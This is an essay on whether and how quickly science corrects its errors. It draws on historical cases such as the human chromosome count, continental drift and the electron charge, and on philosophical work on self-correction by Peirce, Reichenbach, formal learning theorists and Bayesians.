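For more than thirty years, biologists believed that human cells have 48 chromosomes. The zoologist Theophilus Painter had counted them in thin slices of testicle, where they lay in a tangle. He hesitated between 46 and 48, and settled on 48 in 1923. In 1952 T. C. Hsu found that a dilute salt solution makes cells swell and spreads the chromosomes apart, but he still reported 48. In December 1955 Joe Hin Tjio, working with Albert Levan in Sweden, combined this method with a drug that stops cells mid-division, and counted 46. They published the result in 1956, and a British team confirmed it the same year.

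Poor slides explain most of the delay in correcting the human chromosome count from 48 to 46, but probably not the last few years of it. Tjio and Levan mentioned colleagues who had abandoned a study of embryonic liver cells because they kept counting 46 chromosomes, the correct number, and thought they were failing to find two more.

Continental drift took longer to gain acceptance. In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined, pointing to matching coastlines, fossils and rocks on either side of the Atlantic. Most geologists rejected the idea, partly because the forces he suggested were far too weak to move a continent. Around 1930 Arthur Holmes proposed a better mechanism, slow currents of hot rock beneath the crust, but few geologists changed their minds. Oreskes, who wrote a history of the dispute, argues that the missing mechanism cannot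 be the whole explanation, because geologists had accepted the ice ages without agreeing on what caused them. She thinks many American geologists also disliked Wegener's way of arguing because he seemed to them to start from the conclusion.

New evidence from the sea floor ended the dispute. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews reasoned that if new crust forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards, it should record each reversal of the Earth's magnetic field, leaving the same pattern of magnetic stripes on both sides of a ridge. By 1966 surveys had found this pattern, and the widths of the stripes matched the dates of reversals that geologists had worked out from lava on land. Most earth scientists accepted moving continents within a few years, more than half a century after Wegener's proposal. This is close to what Lakatos asked for, a new fact that one programme predicted and its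 rival did not.

A misleading test helped to settle, wrongly, the question of whether bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Doctors blamed ulcers on excess acid, often brought on by stress. In 1954 the American physician Eddy Palmer reported finding none of the suspected bacteria in stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients. His stain showed them poorly, so he would probably have missed any that were there, but his report encouraged the belief that nothing could live in the stomach's acid.

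In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed curved bacteria in samples from inflamed stomachs. He and Barry Marshall grew them in 1982, after leaving the culture dishes over a long Easter weekend. In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria and developed an inflamed stomach, though not an ulcer. Trials provided stronger evidence. In an Austrian trial published in 1993, ulcers returned within a year in 8% of patients who had taken antibiotics and 86% of those who had not. A US expert panel recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients in 1994.

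Ten years is not very long between a new hypothesis and a change in treatment, though people often blame the delay on a stubborn profession. Many healthy people carry the same bacteria, so doctors had good reason to wait for trials. The 25 years after Palmer's report are harder to defend, because a second look with a better stain would have taken little effort.

### Measurements that were surer than they should have been

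Physical constants offer a more systematic way to study correction. Physicists now know many of them so precisely that they can use the modern values to check old measurements, including those that nobody questioned at the time.

In 1986, Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff examined how often physical measurements fell outside their stated uncertainties. According to figures given on the blog Overcoming Bias, 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties fell outside a 98% confidence interval, when only 2% should have. In seven other sets of measurements, the share ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, later compared pairs of measurements of the same quantity. For seven physical constants, 22% of pairs differed by more than two standard uncertainties, compared with an expected 4.6%. About 8% differed by more than five, which should happen less than once in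 a million pairs.

Measurements of the speed of light show how such an error can spread. In 1929 Raymond Birge, a physicist at Berkeley who compiled recommended values, gave it as 299,796 kilometres per second, plus or minus 4. In 1941 he lowered it to 299,776, again plus or minus 4, based on eight results from six investigators using four different methods. The modern value, 299,792.458, is within the range he gave in 1929, but his 1941 figure was too low by about four times its stated error.

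Using several methods should have protected Birge from this. Bokulich and Bocchi report an explanation he heard from his colleague Ernest Lawrence. An experimenter whose first results are far from the accepted value looks for faults in the equipment until the result comes close, and "then he stops!" Methods with separate flaws can still agree on a wrong answer if the people using them all know what answer to expect.

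Feynman (1974), in *Cargo Cult Science*, told a famous story of this kind about the charge of the electron. Robert Millikan's measurement was slightly too low because he had the wrong figure for the viscosity of air. According to Feynman, later physicists looked harder for mistakes when their results were well above Millikan's, so the published values crept up a little at a time. *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) collects 17 reported values, including these:

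| Year | Physicist | Charge (10^-19 coulombs) |
|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Millikan | 1.5920 ± 0.0030 |
| 1928 | Wadlund | 1.5924 ± 0.0023 |
| 1929 | Bäcklin | 1.5988 ± 0.0048 |
| 1931 | Bearden | 1.6031 ± 0.0010 |
| 1935 | Bearden | 1.6023 ± 0.0002 |
| Today | Fixed by definition | 1.6022 |

The values rose in only three steps over three years, and Bäcklin's margin of error already included the modern value. The collection has no measurements between 1917 and 1928, so the error seems to have lasted mainly because few people checked it with a different method. It ended when physicists began using X-ray measurements, which did not depend on the viscosity of air. *Generalized Universal Inference on Risk Minimizers* (2024) suggests that a wider margin of error on Millikan's result might have prevented a delay of "multiple decades", but Bearden's first value came only 18 years after Millikan's.

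No one can tell from the published values whether anyone discarded a high result, so Feynman may still have been right about the psychology. Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* describes a clearer case. In 1915 Einstein and Wander de Haas measured a magnetic property of the electron that they expected to be 1, and got 1.02. The correct value is about 2. The American physicist Samuel Barnett had independently found 2.0 and 2.3, but after hearing of their result he repeated his experiments and reported values between 1.1 and 1.4.

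Physicists could avoid some of these embarrassments by stating wider margins of error. According to Bokulich and Bocchi, the committee that now recommends values for the constants prefers narrower margins because they make disagreements easier to notice, and physicists find mistakes by investigating disagreements. This policy is sensible for people who will keep measuring, but anyone who has to rely on today's value should allow for a larger error than stated.

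### Whether opponents have to die first

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth gains acceptance because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it, not because the opponents are convinced. If he was right, scientists cannot correct a deeply held error much faster than one generation replaces another.

In 1978, David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested whether age affected how readily scientists accepted Darwin's theory of evolution. According to Hektoen International, the study followed the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859 to 1869. Older scientists were somewhat slower to accept the theory, but age explained less than a tenth of the variation. Hektoen International's statement that age had no influence is therefore slightly too strong. Another study found that older geologists accepted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones.

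Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied everyday research rather than scientific revolutions. They identified 452 leading life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. Using software that groups papers by content, they found 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had worked and compared them with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientist was still alive.

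After a star scientist's death, the number of papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The additional papers came mostly from outsiders to the subfield and tended not to build on its earlier work. The number of non-collaborators' papers in the top 1% for citations rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter did not increase.

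Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used grants or journals to keep outsiders away. Outsiders seem not to have wanted to challenge them. However, fewer newcomers arrived where the stars' close collaborators had influence over funding or publication.

This supports a weaker version of Planck's remark. Leading scientists discourage some people from trying other approaches, but outsiders' work increased by 8.6% after a leading scientist's death, so most of it would have happened anyway. The study also measured who published and how often others cited them, not whether anyone's beliefs were false, so a field may have changed direction without correcting an error.

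Theories may also last longer in larger fields. In 2021 Johan Chu and James Evans analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In subjects that published more papers each year, the most-cited papers took a larger share of citations and stayed at the top for longer. Chu and Evans suggest that scientists faced with so many papers fall back on the well-known ones. That would make it harder for a better theory to get noticed, though the most-cited papers could also stay at the top because they are right.

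### What a list of corrected errors leaves out

The mistakes about chromosomes, drifting continents and ulcers are famous because scientists eventually corrected them. A list of such cases, like Stanford University's catalogue, leaves out the mistakes that everyone still believes, so even a long list cannot show what share of errors scientists correct. The pessimistic induction has a similar weakness, because it relies on a list of successful theories that failed, which does not show how many have lasted.

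A list of corrections also makes the process look faster than it is. Suppose a field has 100 false beliefs. Half have a 5% chance of being corrected each year, and the other half are blind spots that nobody will ever find. After 50 years, scientists will have corrected about 46. A historian who studied only those 46 might conclude that errors last about 16 years on average, even though the other 54 would still be in the textbooks.

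Better evidence has to start with a set of claims chosen without regard to whether anyone has corrected them. Researchers could draw a random sample of claims from old journals, test every one, and count how many of the false ones someone had already challenged. The investigation of animal studies of bleeding around the brain came close to this, and nobody had publicly flagged most of the faulty papers it found. That is discouraging, but the investigation covered only one kind of error in one small field.

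Another approach is to plant errors in a paper and count the ones reviewers find. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and colleagues took a paper that the *British Medical Journal* was about to publish, inserted eight weaknesses and sent it to reviewers. The 221 who replied found two on average. The experiment measured only what reviewers notice before publication, and later readers might have caught more.

Two teams could also search the same papers independently. If one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 6 of these are the same, the second team found 30% of the errors the first team found. If it also found 30% of all the errors, its 15 are 30% of a total of about 50. The teams have found 29 between them, so about 21 remain undiscovered. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way.

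This estimate assumes that the teams search in different ways. If they use similar methods, they will tend to find the same errors. If they had found 12 errors in common instead of 6, the estimated total would be 25, and only 2 would seem to remain undiscovered. An error that neither team's methods could reveal would not affect the estimate.

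## What endless testing can guarantee

Biologists took more than thirty years to correct the human chromosome count, and geologists took half a century to accept that continents move. If self-correction means only that science sheds its errors in the long run, such delays do not matter. Peirce gave the best-known argument for self-correction in this sense. He wrote that a test may lead to a false conclusion at any stage, but that "the further application of the same method must correct the error".

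### Drawing balls from an urn

Peirce's argument works best for estimating a proportion. Suppose an urn contains white and black balls. Someone draws a ball at random, notes its colour, puts it back and repeats. Her estimate is the proportion of white balls so far. If the true proportion is p and she has drawn s balls, her likely error depends on this quantity:

e = √(2p(1 − p) ÷ s)

*Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (Mayo, 1996) reproduces Peirce's table of errors for estimating a proportion, such as the share of white balls, from a sample. The estimate will be within 0.477e of the truth half the time, within 1.163e nine times out of ten, and within 1.821e 99 times out of 100, where e is a unit of error that shrinks as the sample grows. If 40% of the balls are white, 1,000 draws will almost always give an estimate within 4 percentage points of the truth, and 100,000 draws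 will almost always give one within 0.4 points.

Bad luck at the start does little lasting harm. If the first 10 balls are all white, her estimate is 100%. If 40% of the next 990 are white, it falls to 40.6%.

Peirce did not think this argument required nature to be uniform, but he did insist that the draws be random and that the person drawing decide what to count before looking at the sample. If she reports white balls more readily than black ones, more draws will only make her more confident in a wrong figure.

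### Whether Peirce proved too little

Scientists mostly ask harder questions than how many balls are white. Laudan (1981), in *Peirce and the trivialization of the self-corrective thesis*, argued that a self-correcting method must eventually expose a false hypothesis and must also supply a replacement closer to the truth.

When researchers estimate a proportion by sampling, the draws that discredit an old estimate also produce a better one. Testing a theory can discredit it without producing a better theory. Astronomers could have searched forever for the hypothetical planet Vulcan without arriving at general relativity. Laudan concluded that Peirce had justified his claim of self-correction for sampling, where it is nearly trivial, but not for the theories that people care about.

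Mayo replies that Laudan expected induction to produce new hypotheses, which Peirce called abduction. Peirce used "induction" to mean testing, and in particular severe testing, which would probably expose an error if there were one. Mayo therefore replaces Laudan's second condition with two others. The tests must be good enough that passing them is evidence for a hypothesis, and scientists must be able to use them to check their own assumptions.

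One of Peirce's examples illustrates her point. The chemist Lyon Playfair noticed that the specific gravities of three forms of carbon (their densities compared with water) were all close to roots of 12, carbon's atomic weight. Diamond's, for instance, is about 3.5, and the square root of 12 is 3.46. Playfair thought he had found a general law. When Peirce fixed the formula in advance, only about half the elements he checked fitted it. He then paired each specific gravity with the atomic weight of a different element, such as carbon's with iodine's, so that any agreement had to be accidental. About as many fitted as before. Peirce found the mistake by working on paper, without having to wait for the long run.

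A new statistical estimate can also quickly correct an earlier one. Suppose a method gives a range that includes the true proportion 99 times out of 100. If one range misses it, a fresh sample has a 99% chance of giving a range that includes it. The philosopher Isaac Levi thought Peirce meant this by self-correction, rather than a promise about a distant future.

Peirce contrasted such tests with the "pooh-pooh argument", his name for believing a claim because nobody has found evidence against it. *Peircean Induction and the Error-Correcting Thesis* (Mayo, 2005) says this crude induction may correct itself, "but with a bang", because nothing warns the believer before a contrary case appears.

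Mayo's version of the thesis is more useful and easier to defend than the one Laudan attacked, but it promises less. Good tests find the errors they are able to detect, provided that the data are suitably connected to what is being studied. Mayo gives the example of a reliably calibrated scale. If a scale always reads a kilogram too high, weighing the same sack on it again will not reveal the error.

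Peirce also probably did not always mean something so modest. Bakalis (2010), in *Philosophical and Historical Dimensions of Charles S. Peirce’s Self-Corrective Thesis (SCT)*, quotes an 1898 lecture in which Peirce said that every kind of inquiry has "the vital power of self-correction". By 1903 Peirce held that abduction, deduction and induction together lead to the truth. Bakalis defends this broader claim, but Laudan's objection still applies, because the combination can succeed only if somebody eventually thinks of the right hypothesis.

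### Reichenbach's defence

In the 1930s the German philosopher Hans Reichenbach tried to justify the same rule of estimation without assuming that balls were drawn at random. Suppose we record whether it rains each day. The share of rainy days may settle toward a limit as the record grows, or it may never settle. If there is a limit, someone who always takes the observed share as her estimate will eventually get as close to it as she likes, and stay there. If there is no limit, no method could find one. She therefore has nothing to lose by using the rule, even if Hume was right that nobody can prove the future will resemble the past.

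But the same argument supports infinitely many other rules. Someone estimating how often a coin lands heads could add 900 imaginary heads and 100 imaginary tails to her record before calculating the share. After 1,000 real tosses with 400 heads, her estimate would be 65%. After a million tosses with 400,000 heads, it would be 40.05%. Her rule reaches the same limit as Reichenbach's, and would do so even if she had started with a billion imaginary heads.

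Reichenbach's argument also doesn't show how close an estimate is to the limit. A coin could land heads 40% of the time in its first million tosses and 90% of the time in the long run, because any finite record is compatible with any limit. Calculating the likely error requires a stronger assumption than the existence of a limit, such as Peirce's assumption that draws are random.

### Which questions have a method that works

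In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam and the computer scientist Mark Gold began to study which questions people can be sure of eventually answering correctly. Philosophers such as Kevin Kelly later developed this work into formal learning theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) introduces it with the example of an ornithologist who examines ravens one at a time and wants to know whether all the ravens she will ever see are black.

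If a scientist says that all ravens are black until she sees one of another colour, she will end up with the right answer whatever she sees, and she will change her mind at most once. A sceptic who refuses to generalise will never make a mistake, but if all ravens are black, he will never answer the question.

A hypothesis is verifiable if, whenever it is true, some finite number of observations will eventually prove it. It is refutable if, whenever it is false, some finite number will eventually disprove it. It is decidable in the limit if there is a method that always settles on the right answer after finitely many changes of mind. These examples concern birds that the ornithologist observes in an endless series:

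| Hypothesis | Type | Changes of mind needed |
|---|---|---|
| The first raven is black | Verifiable and refutable | None, if she looks before answering |
| Some raven is not black | Verifiable only | At most 1 |
| All ravens are black | Refutable only | At most 1 |
| Exactly two swans are black | Decidable in the limit | At most 2 |
| All but finitely many swans are white (the only alternative being that all but finitely many are black) | Decidable in the limit | Finitely many, but with no maximum |
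| Black swans will keep turning up forever | None of these | No number is enough |

She first answers no to "exactly two swans are black", changes to yes when she sees a second black swan, and changes back to no if she sees a third.

The next hypothesis in the table, that all but finitely many swans are white, cannot be refuted by any finite number of observations, because the ornithologist can dismiss every black swan as one of the exceptions. Instead of waiting for a refutation, she does better to follow a rule such as changing sides whenever more than 70% of the swans so far are of the other colour. The exceptions will eventually run out, and the majority will then grow until she settles on the right answer, though she may change her mind many times first.

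Her rule works only because she assumed that one colour has finitely many members. Without that assumption, she faces the last question in the table, whether black swans will keep turning up forever, and no method can settle it. Suppose an opponent chooses which swan she sees next. He shows her white swans until she announces that there will be no more black ones. Then he shows her a black swan, and goes back to white ones until she makes the announcement again. If she ever stops making it, she sees only white swans from then on and never settles on the truth that the black ones have stopped. If she keeps making it, black swans keep turning up, and she is wrong every time. So for any method there is a possible series of swans on which it fails, even if no such opponent exists.

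The claim that scientists eventually correct every error has the same form. If new errors never stopped arising, no method would be sure to settle on the right answer about whether the claim is true, even if people could recognise each error and each correction immediately.

In *Objectivity and Bias*, Belot argues that problems with no guaranteed solution are awkward for philosophers who follow Reichenbach in treating guaranteed convergence on the right answer as the mark of a good method.

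Formal learning theory also applies to real research. Some researchers try to work out how the mind is divided into parts by comparing what healthy and brain-damaged people can do. In 1994 Clark Glymour argued that some rival accounts of the mind fit exactly the same pattern of abilities, so no amount of this evidence could decide between them. Jeffrey Bub replied that the evidence could decide, but only with restrictive assumptions about how the parts connect.

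Particle physics is more encouraging. Oliver Schulte studied a rule for finding conservation laws, which explain why some reactions between particles never happen. The rule is to adopt laws that allow every reaction observed so far and forbid as many others as possible. If there are n known particles, someone who follows the rule will change their mind at most n times. On the data that physicists have, the rule gives laws that make the same predictions as the physicists' own.

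### Why nobody knows when the search is over

The ornithologist can be sure that she will settle on the right answer about ravens, but she may never know that she has. The philosopher William James wrote that "no bell tolls" when science finds the truth.

Suppose there were such a bell. If all ravens are black, it would have to ring eventually, perhaps after 10,000 ravens. But she would have seen the same 10,000 ravens if the next one were white, and the bell would then have rung for a false answer.

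Limiting how many times she can change her mind does not limit how long she might take to do it, so her single change could come after ten ravens or ten million.

Salmon, who raised the problem of the floating bridge, objected that a method can converge on the truth in the long run however crazily it behaves in the short run. Learning theorists answer that people should also try to change their minds as few times as possible. In Goodman's emerald example, someone who expects all emeralds to be green will change her mind at most once, when a blue one appears. Someone who expects every emerald after the third to be blue may have to switch to expecting green ones when the fourth is green, and switch again if a blue one turns up later.

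This is a reason to prefer "green" to "grue" that does not rely on the history of either word. But it does not show that emeralds are more likely to stay green, and the preference depends on which possibilities we consider. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, the same aim favours "grue" in some versions of the riddle.

Statistical hypotheses need a different standard, because no series of tosses strictly contradicts the hypothesis that a coin is fair. Konstantin Genin and Kelly ask that a test's chance of giving the right answer approach 100% as the sample grows. A significance test with a fixed threshold of 0.05 fails this standard because it rejects a fair coin about 5% of the time, however large the sample. Researchers can solve this by lowering the threshold gradually as the sample grows.

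Even a method that meets this standard can become less reliable for a while as it gets more data. In an example from the entry, a method has a 90% chance of correctly finding that a vaccine works if the trial has 1,000 patients, but only an 80% chance if it has 1,500. Genin found that common statistical methods are prone to such drops, though researchers can keep them small in many situations.

### What Bayesians can promise

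Bayesians have convergence theorems of their own. Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* describes a simple case. Someone sees an endless stream of data and knows that it follows one of a list of possible patterns. The list may be infinite, as long as its entries can be numbered. If she gives every pattern a probability above zero and updates by Bayes's rule, her confidence in the true one approaches 100% as the data come in.

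Her starting opinions therefore matter less and less. In the bean example, each failed trial cut the odds that the coating works to a ninth of what they had been. A grower who began at 1,000 to 1 in favour would be less than 2% confident after five failures.

The theorem assumes that the true hypothesis is on the list and starts with a probability above zero. Bayes's rule updates a probability by multiplying it, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there whatever the evidence. Statisticians call the advice to avoid such zeros Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to think it possible that they might be mistaken. The advice is harder to follow for theories that nobody has thought of, because the catch-all hypothesis that stands in for them makes no definite predictions.

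Belot considers people and machines that can only follow rules a computer could carry out. If any such learner can master a class of patterns, a Bayesian under the same restriction can too. But she cannot in general become highly confident in her predictions, even when they keep coming true.

### A coin that fits neither hypothesis

In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk worked out what happens when the truth is not on the list. Under fairly general conditions, belief concentrates on the hypothesis closest to the truth, even if that hypothesis is false. For a coin that lands heads with probability p and a hypothesis that puts the probability at q, the measure of distance is:

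divergence = p × ln(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

Suppose a coin lands heads 40% of the time, but an investigator considers only 20% and 50% as possibilities. The divergence per toss is 0.105 for the 20% hypothesis and 0.020 for the 50% hypothesis, so her belief will converge on 50%. If she starts with even odds and gets 40 heads in 100 tosses, the odds in favour of 50% rise to about 4,700 to 1. After 400 heads in 1,000 tosses, they are about 5 × 10^36 to 1, and she is almost certain of the false hypothesis that the coin is fair.

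She could discover this by testing her favoured hypothesis directly. A fair coin should give about 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, with a standard error of √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 15.8. Her 400 heads are 6.3 standard errors too few, a gap that a fair coin would produce less than once in a billion attempts. The comparison didn't reveal this because the 20% hypothesis did even worse, with its prediction almost 16 standard errors from her result.

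A Bayesian can fairly reply that nobody should have considered only two possibilities. If the investigator spreads her probability over every value from 0% to 100%, her belief will converge on 40%. Many Bayesian statisticians also check whether their data look like what their model predicts, and expand the model if they don't. But applying Bayes's rule to the original two hypotheses would never have led her to consider others. She needed a test that could show both were false, the kind of check on one's own assumptions that Mayo finds in Peirce.

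The longer list can fail in the same way. Suppose the coin gives 400 heads in a row and then 600 tails. The investigator will still conclude that it lands heads about 40% of the time, and a test that only counts heads won't reveal a problem. She has wrongly assumed that the tosses are independent. Testing the order of the results would expose the mistake at once, but she has to think of doing it.

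### Whether Bayesians are too sure of themselves

The convergence theorems imply that a Bayesian must be certain in advance that she will reach the truth. Belot objects in *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013) that this makes "a certain sort of arrogance rationally mandatory". For example, before the first toss, the coin investigator would have given a probability of 1 to learning how often the coin lands heads, because she was certain that the answer was 20% or 50%.

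In Belot's own example, someone sees the binary digits of a number one at a time and has to decide whether the number is rational, that is, a fraction of whole numbers. The digits of a rational number eventually repeat. Belot points out that for any Bayesian, even one who has left out no possibility, there is a rich infinite family of sequences that would stop her from converging on the truth.

The opponent from the swan example could produce a sequence of digits that defeats her. He repeats a pattern until she is nearly sure the number is rational, then gives irregular digits until she is nearly sure it is irrational, and keeps alternating forever. If she stops changing her mind, he can leave her with the wrong answer. Yet before she sees any digits, she assigns a combined probability of zero to all the sequences that would defeat her.

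*Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2022) replies that most of the worry disappears if we consider learning from a large but finite number of observations. Nobody will ever see an infinite sequence, and someone who is certain that she will eventually converge can still doubt that a million observations will be enough. *Pride and Probability* adds that convergence is typical, in a precise mathematical sense, for several natural classes of problems, but that sufficiently complex classes contain problems for which failure is typical.

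This is a good defence of Bayesian methods for people with limited data. But the theorems don't show when to stop worrying about error, because they establish what happens in the limit and not how many observations are enough. The coin is a more serious warning for scientists than Belot's sequences, because investigators often leave the true hypothesis off their list, while there is no obvious reason to expect the particular data that would defeat them.
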